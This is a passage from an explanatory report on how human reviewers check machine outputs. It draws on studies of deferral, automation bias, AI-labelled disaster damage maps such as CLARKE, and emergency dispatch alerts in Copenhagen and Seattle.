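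Favouring the common answer is reasonable when all mistakes are equally serious, because it reduces the total number of mistakes. But a border agency would rather question some honest travellers than miss one person with a stolen passport, and reviewers who favour "match" are more likely to miss that person.

### When the same answer keeps coming up

Pesenti and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, which produced the opposite error. They asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The pictures came from those a real deferral system had passed on, but the researchers chose them by hand and set the mix for each group. Nobody told participants the mix or whether their answers were right. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

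| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Correct on smooth galaxies | Correct on non-smooth galaxies | Pictures that people called smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | about 57% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | about 47% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | about 40% |

People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. Overall, they got 75 percent right with an even mix and about 65 percent with either uneven mix. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart hardly changed, since d′ works out to roughly 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2 from the top row down. Accuracy fell because their answers stayed fairly close to half and half, as the last column shows, while the true share of smooth galaxies ranged from 90 to 10 percent.

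A 90 percent share is plausible. When Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral systems on very few examples of one kind of galaxy, that kind made up about 90 percent of the pictures deferred by two of the systems and 67 percent of those deferred by the third. This part of the study collected no new human judgements.

The researchers suggest that participants distrusted long runs of identical answers, like students who doubt a multiple-choice test when the answer is "B" five times running. As evidence, they report that people in the lopsided groups were wrong more often when they changed their answer after a long run of identical ones. But this pattern could arise even if nobody noticed the runs. If nine in ten galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", and switching to "non-smooth" is usually a mistake whatever prompted it. The researchers call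 the analysis exploratory.

People missed rare mismatches in some face experiments but labelled too many galaxies as the rare type in the galaxy experiment, plausibly because they had different beliefs about how common the rare cases were. Mueller's participants knew that mismatches were rare. Papesh and Goldinger's could learn this from feedback on their decisions, and Kokje's could guess it from an AI that kept answering "match". The people sorting galaxies had no such clue and may have assumed an even split. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying what reviewers know about the same queue.

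Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. That should help where reviewers see too many problems, as the galaxy sorters did with the rarer kind of galaxy. But if problems are rare, the face experiments suggest that reviewers who know this will miss more of them, so an agency should decide whether false alarms or missed problems are worse before telling reviewers.

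### Trust formed on uncertain cases

Reviewers who see only routed cases get a poor impression of the software. In the building example, the software is right on 90 percent of all labels but only 70 percent of those it routes. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested how such an impression carries over to other cases. It studied active learning, which trains a classifier by asking people about the items it is least sure of.

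The 605 participants learned to tell two breeds of dog apart. They then checked the classifier's labels on 25 photographs, some degraded to make them harder to classify. After a pause in which the classifier was supposedly learning from their answers, they checked 25 more, and this time everyone saw a mix of high-confidence and low-confidence labels. The researchers had simulated the classifier from earlier participants' answers, and it did not actually learn during the pause.

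| First 25 photographs | Labels that people changed on the next 25 | Average trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 5.2 |
| Random mix | 17% | 5.7 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 5.9 |

People thus overruled the same classifier about twice as often when the first 25 photographs they saw were ones it was uncertain about, rather than ones it was confident about. Given its design, the classifier should have been wrong on roughly a fifth of the later photographs. People who started with uncertain cases changed about that many labels, and people who started with confident cases changed about half as many. But these totals don't show whether people changed the right labels, so starting with uncertain cases may have reduced over-reliance, increased under-reliance, or done some of both.

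The result is consistent with the lower trust that Salehi and colleagues found at higher deferral rates. It also gives some reason to doubt that people relax about outputs the system has not routed. Reviewing doubtful labels may make people somewhat more suspicious of confident ones, which is useful, and on this evidence reviewers who see only confident labels would be easier to mislead.

### When referrals outpace reviewers

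A fixed threshold sets how doubtful a case must be before it goes to a person, but it doesn't control how many cases go. Suppose the damage-mapping software labels 10,000 buildings a day and routes the 2,000 that score below 0.80, and the agency's staff can review 2,200 a day. Then haze spoils the satellite images for three days, and 3,500 labels a day fall below the threshold. The backlog grows by 1,300 a day and reaches 3,900, so a building routed at the end of the third day waits nearly two days for a reviewer. When the haze clears, the staff can review only 200 more buildings a day than the software routes, so they need almost three weeks to catch up.

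Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out how a system should route cases under these conditions. They studied social media, where software immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post and sends some posts to reviewers who can reverse the decision. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. A correct review helps only if it comes while people are still looking at the post.

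One of their simulations shows how a fixed rule fails. In each short period, an average of 0.2 probably harmless posts and 0.4 borderline posts arrive. Each reviewer finishes 0.05 posts per period. Nine reviewers work for 4,000 periods, then two work for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the software sends reviewers all the borderline posts and no others. Nine reviewers can finish 0.45 posts per period, so they keep up. During a shortage, two reviewers can finish only 0.10, so the backlog grows by 0.3 per period and reaches 300. When all nine return, they can reduce the backlog by only 200 over the next 4,000 periods, so 100 posts are still waiting when the next shortage begins. Every cycle adds about 100 more. Even after the first shortage, a new post at the back of the queue would wait about 670 periods, but posts matter for only 500 in the main version of the simulation.

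Lykouris and Weng's rule takes the backlog into account. It sends a post to a person when:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods for which the post matters, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much harm justifies a longer queue. In the simulation, r is about 0.35 for a borderline post and 0.08 for a probably harmless one. If β is 0.03, the software sends a borderline post to reviewers if at most five others of its type are waiting, and a probably harmless one if at most one is. The more posts of the same type are waiting, the greater the expected harm must be for the software to send another.

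In the simulation, this rule did nearly as well as an idealised benchmark with the same number of reviewers. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty but not to the backlog. The penalty for a referral, d in Chow's rule, is no longer constant, because each new case delays others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that refer questions to busy experts.

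A rule based on queues can still leave a whole class of cases unreviewed. In a second simulation, Lykouris and Weng had the software learn from reviewers' decisions as they were made. Ninety-five percent of one type of post were harmful, but under a simpler version of the rule, reviewers never saw any posts of that type because the queue of other posts was always longer. As a result, the software never learned that most of them were harmful. The researchers solved this by occasionally giving priority to a post of a type the software has too little data on, one at a time to avoid using up the reviewers' capacity.

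These results come from theory and simulations, which assume that reviewers are always right and don't change their pace when work piles up. Real reviewers with a long queue may well hurry. The pathologists described earlier relied on the AI more under a time limit. If reviewers with a backlog do the same, they will accept more of the software's wrong guesses on the cases it was least sure about, and keeping the queue short would matter more than these simulations suggest.

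## Does human review catch errors in machine-made disaster maps?

Disasters can produce the same kind of backlog. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that drone teams at recent disasters delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could look through. Software can label the buildings within minutes, and people can then check the labels. In the documented cases, people caught failures that had spoiled a whole map. It is unclear how often they catch a wrong label on a single building, and some wrong labels can't be spotted in the image the reviewer gets.

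### From image to decision

CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, labels damage in drone images. Its name stands for Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices. As Manzini and colleagues describe it, a map of damaged buildings takes six steps:

1. A drone team photographs an area from above, and mapping software joins the photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
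2. The system lays building outlines from an existing database over the image.
3. A neural network gives each pixel a damage class.
4. The system adds up the pixels inside each outline and gives the whole building one class: "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage", "destroyed" or "un-classified", which means that the outline contains no obvious building.
5. The system turns the classes into a map with coloured outlines, a list of addresses and a count of the buildings in each class.
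6. A person checks these products and passes them to emergency managers, who can use them to decide where to search, send aid or inspect buildings.

The system can lose information about uncertainty when it combines pixel labels into one label for a building. If the network labels 520 of a building's 1,000 pixels "no damage" and 480 "major damage", the building is labeled "no damage" and gets the same green outline as one with all 1,000 pixels labeled "no damage".

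More information about the system's uncertainty can be lost before its results reach emergency managers. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Hurricane Debby in August 2024, managers received coloured maps, files with each building's location and damage class, and bar charts of confidence scores for each class. The charts could show how confident the system was about "minor damage" labels in general, but not which houses to check. The one mapping specialist at the emergency operations centre was soon overloaded, so for Hurricane Helene in September the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses. An address listed with a damage class is easy to act on, but it doesn't show whether the system nearly chose a different class.

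Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019) warned in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning for Disaster Risk Management* that many systems in this field communicate their uncertainty poorly, which makes misuse more likely.

### Do crisp maps look too trustworthy?

Cartographers have long believed that people trust maps too readily. In *Situating Trust in Cartography*, Prestby lists five possible reasons but stresses how little evidence there is: maps look authoritative, objective and realistic, they are everywhere, and they show things that people could not otherwise see. In an experiment by Muehlenhaus, readers trusted the most official-looking of four map styles most. It had a legend, data sources and several layers of information, but the styles differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which feature mattered.

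The psychological theories that Prestby draws on don't clearly predict how emergency managers will judge visual material. People tend to examine it closely when they have a large stake in the subject and judge it quickly when they have little. Emergency managers have a large stake, but they also have too much information, which pushes people towards quick judgements.

One possible remedy is to show the uncertainty on the map. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, tested this with 161 American adults. Each participant rated how well 12 words, such as "accurate" and "honest", described each of six maps of the United States. The maps used circles of different sizes to show a statistic for each state, such as the rate of binge drinking. The circles had sharp edges for 82 participants, while the other 79 saw circles that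 were blurrier where the figure was less certain.

The blurring cut the odds of a higher trust rating by 63 percent. A reader with a 50 percent chance of rating a sharp map at least 6 out of 7 would have roughly a 27 percent chance of rating a blurred one that high. Trust fell further as uncertainty rose, but trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in sharp ones. The blurring mostly lowered ratings for words such as "correct" and "error-free". It made no significant difference to ratings for "fair" and "honest", so readers seem to have doubted the data more than the mapmaker.

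Srivastava and colleagues measured trust in whole maps, so their experiment can't show whether readers distrusted only the blurred states, as the designer of a damage map would want. An emergency manager who sees many blurred houses might discount the clear ones too. The researchers also invented the uncertainty levels for the experiment, so they could not test whether trust matched real accuracy.

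There is less evidence on how showing uncertainty affects decisions. Srivastava and colleagues cite one experiment in which people took better precautions when weather forecasts gave a range of values instead of a single value. In another, showing uncertainty on hazard maps changed which houses people chose, and risk-takers interpreted the uncertainty differently from cautious people. They also describe colour schemes that make uncertain values less prominent so that readers don't read too much into them. This is a mild form of withholding, and it could backfire on a damage map because a faded house might look undamaged.

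### CLARKE after two hurricanes

Manzini and colleagues trained and tested CLARKE on the largest known collection of labelled drone images of disasters, in which 130 people had labelled 21,716 buildings from ten US disasters. They trained eight models on 17,624 of these buildings and tested them on the other 4,092, which came from two hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak that were not in the training data. This makes the test realistic, because a model used after a new disaster will not have been trained on images of it.

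They scored the models with F1, which they calculated for each damage class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The score fell to 0.524 without corrections to the position of the building outlines. Macro F1 combines precision (the share of buildings with a given label that belong in that class) and recall (the share of buildings in a class that get its label), then averages the results across the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a class had an F1 of 0.554 and equal precision and recall, about 45 percent of the labels for that class would be wrong.

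The researchers used this model after Debby and Helene to assess 415 buildings in Florida, which took 18 minutes. Members of the research team inspected all the outputs, with no routing by confidence, before emergency managers got them. Reviewing every output is feasible for 415 buildings but would be much harder for the 10,000 in the earlier example. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement can't last, and they want future models to indicate when errors are likely.

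The clearest example of reviewers catching errors comes from Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene. Because the wireless connection was poor, the image was sent at a reduced resolution of 25.3 centimetres per pixel, about 15 times coarser than the other drone image from that storm. Manzini and colleagues judged the labels invalid and did not send them on, so the 415 buildings include some whose labels never reached an emergency manager. When the researchers later got the full-resolution image, the model gave 82.6 percent of the Dekle Beach buildings a different label.

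That figure measures disagreement, and some of the full-resolution labels may have been wrong too. Still, a model whose labels change for four buildings in five is too unreliable to base a map on. A reviewer could learn from the image file, without checking any labels, that the image was much coarser than the ones the model had trained on.

Another problem was that the building outlines did not line up with the image. The researchers made 13 manual adjustments to correct 46 outlines at Dekle Beach, and the model gave different labels with aligned and misaligned outlines in 39.1 percent of cases. A person can often see the misalignment at a glance because the coloured shape sits beside the roof instead of on it. A confidence score may not reveal it, since the model could assign high confidence to a label based on the wrong patch of ground.

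Manzini and colleagues do not report how many individual labels the inspectors changed, so it is unclear from the deployment how many ordinary mistakes they caught or missed. The people who receive the maps may not catch many mistakes. The team trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how well the model performed. They mainly wanted to know whether its outputs would fit into their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 9 expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said "maybe".

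### The road errors at CURSE'26

In May 2026, agencies and volunteer organisations in Florida and Missouri practised the whole process in the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE'26). *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports how CLARKE did on nine large images with 320 buildings and about 50 kilometres of road. Nearly everything in the images was intact because no disaster had happened.

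The researchers conclude that building assessment is mature, based on a micro F1 of 0.834. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of correct labels. The score is weaker evidence than it suggests because only 31 of the buildings showed any damage, so a program that labelled every building "no damage" could have scored as high as 0.90. The researchers call the exercise a strong test of the workflow but a weak test of the model. The score also can't be compared with the earlier 0.554, which weighted all classes equally and came from a different model.

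The road assessment failed because CLARKE labelled 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent. Even if it found all the real damage, about six of every seven kilometres it labelled as damaged were fine. In one image with only 250 metres of road, it marked nearly 80 percent as "total damage". Its failure in a dense urban area mattered more, because it labelled half of nearly 23 kilometres of road there as damaged.

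Misalignment seems to have been the most important cause. The model depends on the line from the road database running down the middle of the road. Where the line was off, especially on roads with a central strip, the model assessed the ground beside the road. Shadows, dark tar surfaces and overhanging trees also caused errors.

The researchers noticed the problem by comparing CLARKE's labels with the images. One of them was the exercise's data manager, whose job included examining the results before emergency managers got them. The mismatch was so obvious that they saw no need to tabulate the errors. They report that participants were satisfied with CLARKE's outputs overall, but not whether any emergency manager spotted the false damage or whether the road maps went out during the exercise.

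This error was unusually easy to catch. Everyone knew that no hurricane had struck, so a map showing a third of the roads as damaged was implausible before anyone checked the streets. After a real hurricane, the same map might look about right. The reviewers also had sharp drone images that showed intact asphalt.

The researchers give no confidence scores for the roads, so it is unknown whether a confidence threshold would have caught the road errors. Automated systems can make errors with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and this was the first time CLARKE had been given whole images without disaster damage. Manzini and colleagues plan to work on automatic measures of uncertainty so that the system can flag such situations itself.

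For now, catching errors in the maps depends on one skilled person. The drone teams, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact with one another, and the emergency managers expect the maps to be right. Manzini and colleagues argue that checking the maps requires expertise in machine learning and more than "a casual glance". They warn that developers who skip this check could be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

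The need for speed makes this safeguard harder to keep. CLARKE took an average of 3.5 minutes per image, but uploading an image to the data manager took about an hour, even with working networks. The researchers therefore want drone teams to run the software on laptops in the field. That would avoid most of the delay, but a field team may not include anyone with the data manager's skills.

### When the image itself is not enough

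Careful review can't recover damage that the image doesn't show. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, measured how often this might matter by comparing drone and satellite labels for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People made both sets of labels, using the same five classes and building outlines. The drone images showed details of 2 to 5 centimetres, while the satellite images showed details of 30 to 64 centimetres.

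Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, so the researchers compared the labels in several ways.

| Labels compared | Share that differed |
|---|---|
| Two satellite images of the same building | 7.4% |
| Drone image and whichever satellite image agreed best | 29.0% |
| Drone image and the satellite image closest to it in time | 32% |
| Drone image and whichever satellite image agreed least | 36% |

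The satellite labels usually showed less damage than the drone labels. For every building with a "major damage" label in both sets, about 2.4 others had "major damage" in the drone labels but "minor damage" or "no damage" in the satellite labels. Both sets included about the same number of destroyed buildings, which are easy to recognise from any height.

Human reviewers of the satellite labels had already rejected or edited 41 percent of the image sections. A committee then looked at all the satellite views of each building together and changed 24 percent of the labels. Review corrected many inconsistencies, but at least 29 percent of the final labels still disagreed with the drone labels. The 7.4 percent may be somewhat too low, because seeing the satellite views side by side could have nudged the committee towards giving them matching labels.

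A careful reviewer who has only a satellite image may well confirm the label "no damage" for a house with part of a wall missing. This mistake is not automation bias, but the house now counts as checked, which gives the emergency manager more reason to believe a label that is no more accurate than before.

Better calibration to satellite labels wouldn't help either. If engineers train and calibrate a model on labels that people made from satellite images, a score of 0.95 is the chance that a person looking at the image would agree with the model, not the chance that the house is sound. Manzini and colleagues write that a model with no errors on such labels could still disagree with another source on 29 percent of buildings.

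A desk reviewer therefore cannot resolve every doubtful case. A misaligned outline needs someone to move it, but a blurred roof needs a better image. A house that may have flooded needs a street photograph or a visit, since water damage is often invisible from above. Drones could supply many of the better images. They typically fly the day after a disaster, while redirecting a satellite may take days. However, a drone covers only a neighbourhood, while a satellite covers a whole county. Manzini and colleagues recommend that systems give calibrated labels that account for what other views might show, instead of one firm label based on a single view.

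Damage assessments based on drone images can be wrong. Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to compare with, so they could not say which source was right about any building. They cite a National Academies report on Hurricane Laura, after which people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, mislabelled damage in drone images, with no automated labels to follow. The mistakes led to the demolition of houses that their owners could have repaired, and the agencies involved rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

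### How mapping organisations check their maps

The Copernicus Emergency Management Service, which makes disaster maps for the European Union, still seems to rely on people to grade building damage. Its rapid mapping teams have followed a written guide to interpreting images since October 2017, according to *Building Damage Assessment*, guidance from IWG-SEM, an international working group on emergency mapping. Salamon's *Examples from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service* (2026) shows that the service was still investigating AI for this task in June 2026. The service has moved further with burnt areas, for which software produces an intermediate result in 7 to 12 seconds, while a person takes 2 to 3 minutes.

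The same service's flood monitoring is fully automated and starts without any request from a user, according to the Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *Global Flood Monitoring Annual Product and Service Quality Assessment Report 2023* (2024). Reimer, Stachl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Product Definition Document* that three separate algorithms analyse each new radar image and the system combines their results. Users also get a layer showing the likelihood, from 0 to 100 percent, that each pixel is classified correctly. Other layers warn about wind, snow or dry soil that may have lowered the map's quality.

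The extra layers preserve the confidence information that a map of building labels often loses, but nobody reviews the doubtful pixels before the map goes out. Users have to notice the layers and decide what to do about them. According to the European Commission's JRC, experts check the service's accuracy later by interpreting images of selected floods themselves. Like an audit, this check can improve the next version but not the map that rescuers are using.

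The flood service also withholds results where radar can't detect water reliably, such as in cities and dense vegetation. This reflects the limits of the radar more accurately than a guess with a low score, but it can lead to omission errors because someone in a hurry could mistake a blank part of the map for dry land. *The Fully Automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring Service* (Wagner, 2025) reports that, after three years of operation, there were gaps between what the service can do and what its users need.

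The United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) says on its page for AI-detected floods that the results are preliminary and have "not yet been validated in the field". It asks readers to send in observations from the ground, which could supply evidence that the satellite lacks. But the warning covers the entire map, so it doesn't show readers which parts are doubtful. The word "Verify" on every instruction in Skitka's experiment had a similar limitation. UNITAR's *Satellite image analysis for disaster mapping* describes UNOSAT's rapid flood mapping as only partly automated at the time, with analysts still doing many of the tasks.

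At the World Food Programme (WFP), an automated system compares radar images from before and after a disaster to find possible building damage. WFP presents the results as a way to decide which places to assess first. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary visit. Missing a damaged building is more serious, because that building may wait longest for an inspector.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, whose volunteers make maps for aid agencies, has used the most thorough check. After one disaster, it combined damage predictions from its own AI tool, fAIr, with those from a Microsoft lab. According to AWS, volunteers validated every prediction in an app called MapSwipe, and the team did not release the raw predictions as final data. Checking every prediction lets volunteers review high-confidence errors as well as uncertain labels, though they may still miss mistakes.

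The team's developers have also planned a permanent link between the two tools. *fAIrSwipe* (2025) proposes that several volunteers judge each AI-drawn building before it enters OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. Agreement among volunteers can filter out careless answers, but it is less effective at catching errors when damage or buildings are hard to see, because all the volunteers look at the same image.

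A volunteer who only confirms or rejects the AI's outlines also won't find buildings that the AI missed, so someone has to search the rest of the image. Researchers who examined AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap found that the AI had missed a significant number of real buildings in the place they studied, according to Heidelberg University's GIScience Blog.

None of these descriptions includes a rule that sends low-confidence labels to a person. People check every label, check a sample afterwards, or leave checking to the map's users. Disaster mapping therefore offers no direct evidence yet on whether sending uncertain labels to reviewers works.

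### What other fields suggest about map reviewers

There seems to be no published experiment on automation bias among analysts who check damage maps or emergency managers who use them. Humanitarian mappers have compared AI-assisted and manual mapping, but not to study automation bias. In *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025), 26 people mapped buildings with and without AI, and the researchers analysed speed, accuracy and satisfaction. Those measures don't distinguish AI mistakes that people accepted from mistakes they made themselves. In an earlier comparison that bo_hot (2021) summarised for the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, most participants were open to using AI in their mapping, but that is little evidence of how well they would check its output.

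In the closest experiment, people supervised simulated drone missions. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants correctly understood 62.5 percent of a mission's status when the drone had made the right decision and 23 percent when it had made a wrong one. Five experts also accepted a drone's false report that a person was present. The researchers conclude that the drones' explanations made automation bias worse, but these figures don't compare results with and without explanations.

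In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The effect of extra work is the finding most likely to apply to disaster maps, because map reviewers also accept or correct many small suggestions one at a time. Accepting an outline can take one tap, while redrawing it takes several clicks. If the result holds for maps, an agency could reduce accepted errors by making a correction as quick as an approval.

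The precision of a map's symbols may also matter. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) describes a visual search task in which a headset gave people cues about the target. When the cue was wrong, people made errors about 92 percent of the time if it marked an exact location and 60 percent of the time if it was only an icon. The researchers attribute most of the errors with location cues, and about half of those with the icon, to automation bias. A red outline around one house resembles an exact location cue. Shading a whole block as "probably damaged" might make people look more carefully, but it would also help rescuers less when the software was right.

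Training and motivation probably reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the gap doesn't measure how much a course would help map analysts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, and attributes the difference to online workers having little incentive to check. Incentives can't fully explain automation bias, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were experts at a familiar task and still did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

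None of these rates would transfer directly to damage maps. The wildlife photographs give a better idea of what to expect in cases sent to human reviewers, because the reviewers there also had to judge unclear images taken from a fixed view, and many of the images that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. MapSwipe would be a convenient place to measure the rates for damage maps. Its organisers could show the AI's label to half of the volunteers and only the image to the other half, then compare both groups' answers with later ground inspections.

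## Do emergency staff correct wrong machine alerts?

Analysts can spend hours checking a damage map, but a dispatcher may have less than two minutes to recognise what is wrong with a patient. The evidence on how people handle machine advice in emergencies is mixed. In an online experiment, people followed biased advice, while in a trial on real calls, dispatchers missed some emergencies that a machine had correctly flagged. At a school in Maryland, reviewers rightly cancelled a false alert, but armed police still came. None of these systems sent only its uncertain outputs to people, so the evidence is more about human checking in general than about routing.

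### Recommendations and flags on crisis calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 lay people to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

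One group decided without AI. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early language model. Some of them got an unbiased version, and the rest got one that the researchers had trained, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation, which named an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), or a flag, which only described the call ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

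The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means no difference from white men, or from men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Participants and the man's identity | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
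| Lay people, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police on 40 percent of white men would call them on about 51 percent of African-American men in the same situations. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against this effect.

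Adam and colleagues think recommendations encouraged blind acceptance, while flags left people free to use their own judgement. A recommendation to call the police already includes a decision about how much risk justifies sending them, so a participant can accept it without thinking further. After a flag, the participant still has to decide what to do, most obviously by rereading the summary. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action.

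However, the flags may have done little harm because people ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8 and lay people's by 3.8, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on either group. The unbiased model's flags did not clearly influence lay people either, so for them flagging removed the benefit of the advice along with the bias. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased flags, which raised their odds of calling the police by 57 percent. The researchers suggest that clinicians discounted the biased flags because that model flagged violence implausibly often.

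The two styles differed in frequency as well as wording. A recommendation appeared on every call, but a flag appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence. The experiment measured whether decisions depended on race and religion, not whether they were correct. It also provides little evidence about decisions under pressure, because the researchers excluded everyone who finished the survey in under five minutes.

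### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first emergency call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software alerts helped dispatchers in Copenhagen recognize cardiac arrests. The dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics. Software analyzed their calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance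 and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The trial ran for 16 months, from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The main comparison covers 654 calls that the software classified as suspected arrests and a national registry later confirmed as arrests.

| Outcome | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 304 of 336 (90.5%) | 296 of 318 (93.1%) |
| Average time from the alert to recognition | 22 seconds | 20 seconds |
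| Calls in which dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of the tested differences was statistically significant. Yet the software recognised 85.0 percent of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. A simulation that replaced the dispatchers' decisions with the software's would have predicted a clear improvement, but dispatchers who saw the alerts hardly improved.

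One reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial could count only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those without help. People and machines again seem to have found many of the same cases easy. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, which was impossible from a baseline of 90.5 percent. The results are still compatible with a gain of up to about 7 points, so they don't show that the alerts were useless.

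False alerts are probably another reason. Only 17.8 percent of the software's alerts were right, compared with 55.8 percent of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, but also to send 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest. On these figures, when dispatchers had not treated a call as a cardiac arrest, only about one in 29 alerts was right.

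*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that dispatchers also had no quick way to check an alert, because the software did not explain its predictions. It could not show them, for example, that the caller's description of the patient's breathing had triggered the alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would hide some of the software's benefit.

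The trial is evidence that emergency staff can under-rely on a machine. In 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert (7 percent), the dispatcher never recognised a real arrest. The low odds that an alert is correct aren't enough to judge whether the dispatchers were right to hold back, because a rare correct alert can justify many false ones when a life depends on it. Still, ignoring an alert that is usually false may seem reasonable to a dispatcher who has just spoken to the caller.

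The trial can't show how dispatchers would react if the software were reliable enough for them to expect an alert at every cardiac arrest. They might then listen less carefully when no alert appeared, and so make omission errors. In Copenhagen, they had good reason not to assume that no alert meant no arrest, because the software missed 15 percent of arrests, half of its alerts were hidden, and its servers were down for about a quarter of all calls.

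### Live prompts in Seattle

AI has since spread to many more dispatch centres. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42 percent of US 911 emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought centres should first use AI for routine tasks, such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Since December 2023, AI software from the Danish company Corti has monitored all medical calls to Seattle's fire department and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. According to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. At a council hearing in September 2026, the fire chief stressed that the decision "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials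 question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

The prompts seem to have more influence than the alerts in Copenhagen did. Corti announced in 2024 that calls sent to the nurse line had risen by 50 percent, a figure the department later corrected to 32 percent. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who also worked on the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but they still used the nurse line at different rates, which suggests that they were not all simply following the software.

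The 32 percent rise in transfers could mean that the AI corrected a habit of sending too many ambulances, or that dispatchers now accept wrong prompts. Corti says the extra transfers followed the department's protocols, but the public figures don't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require knowing what happened to the callers, and the city doesn't track how long people on the nurse line wait for an ambulance. In May 2026 the department had no figures on whether the AI had improved outcomes. In September officials said the University of Washington was evaluating it.

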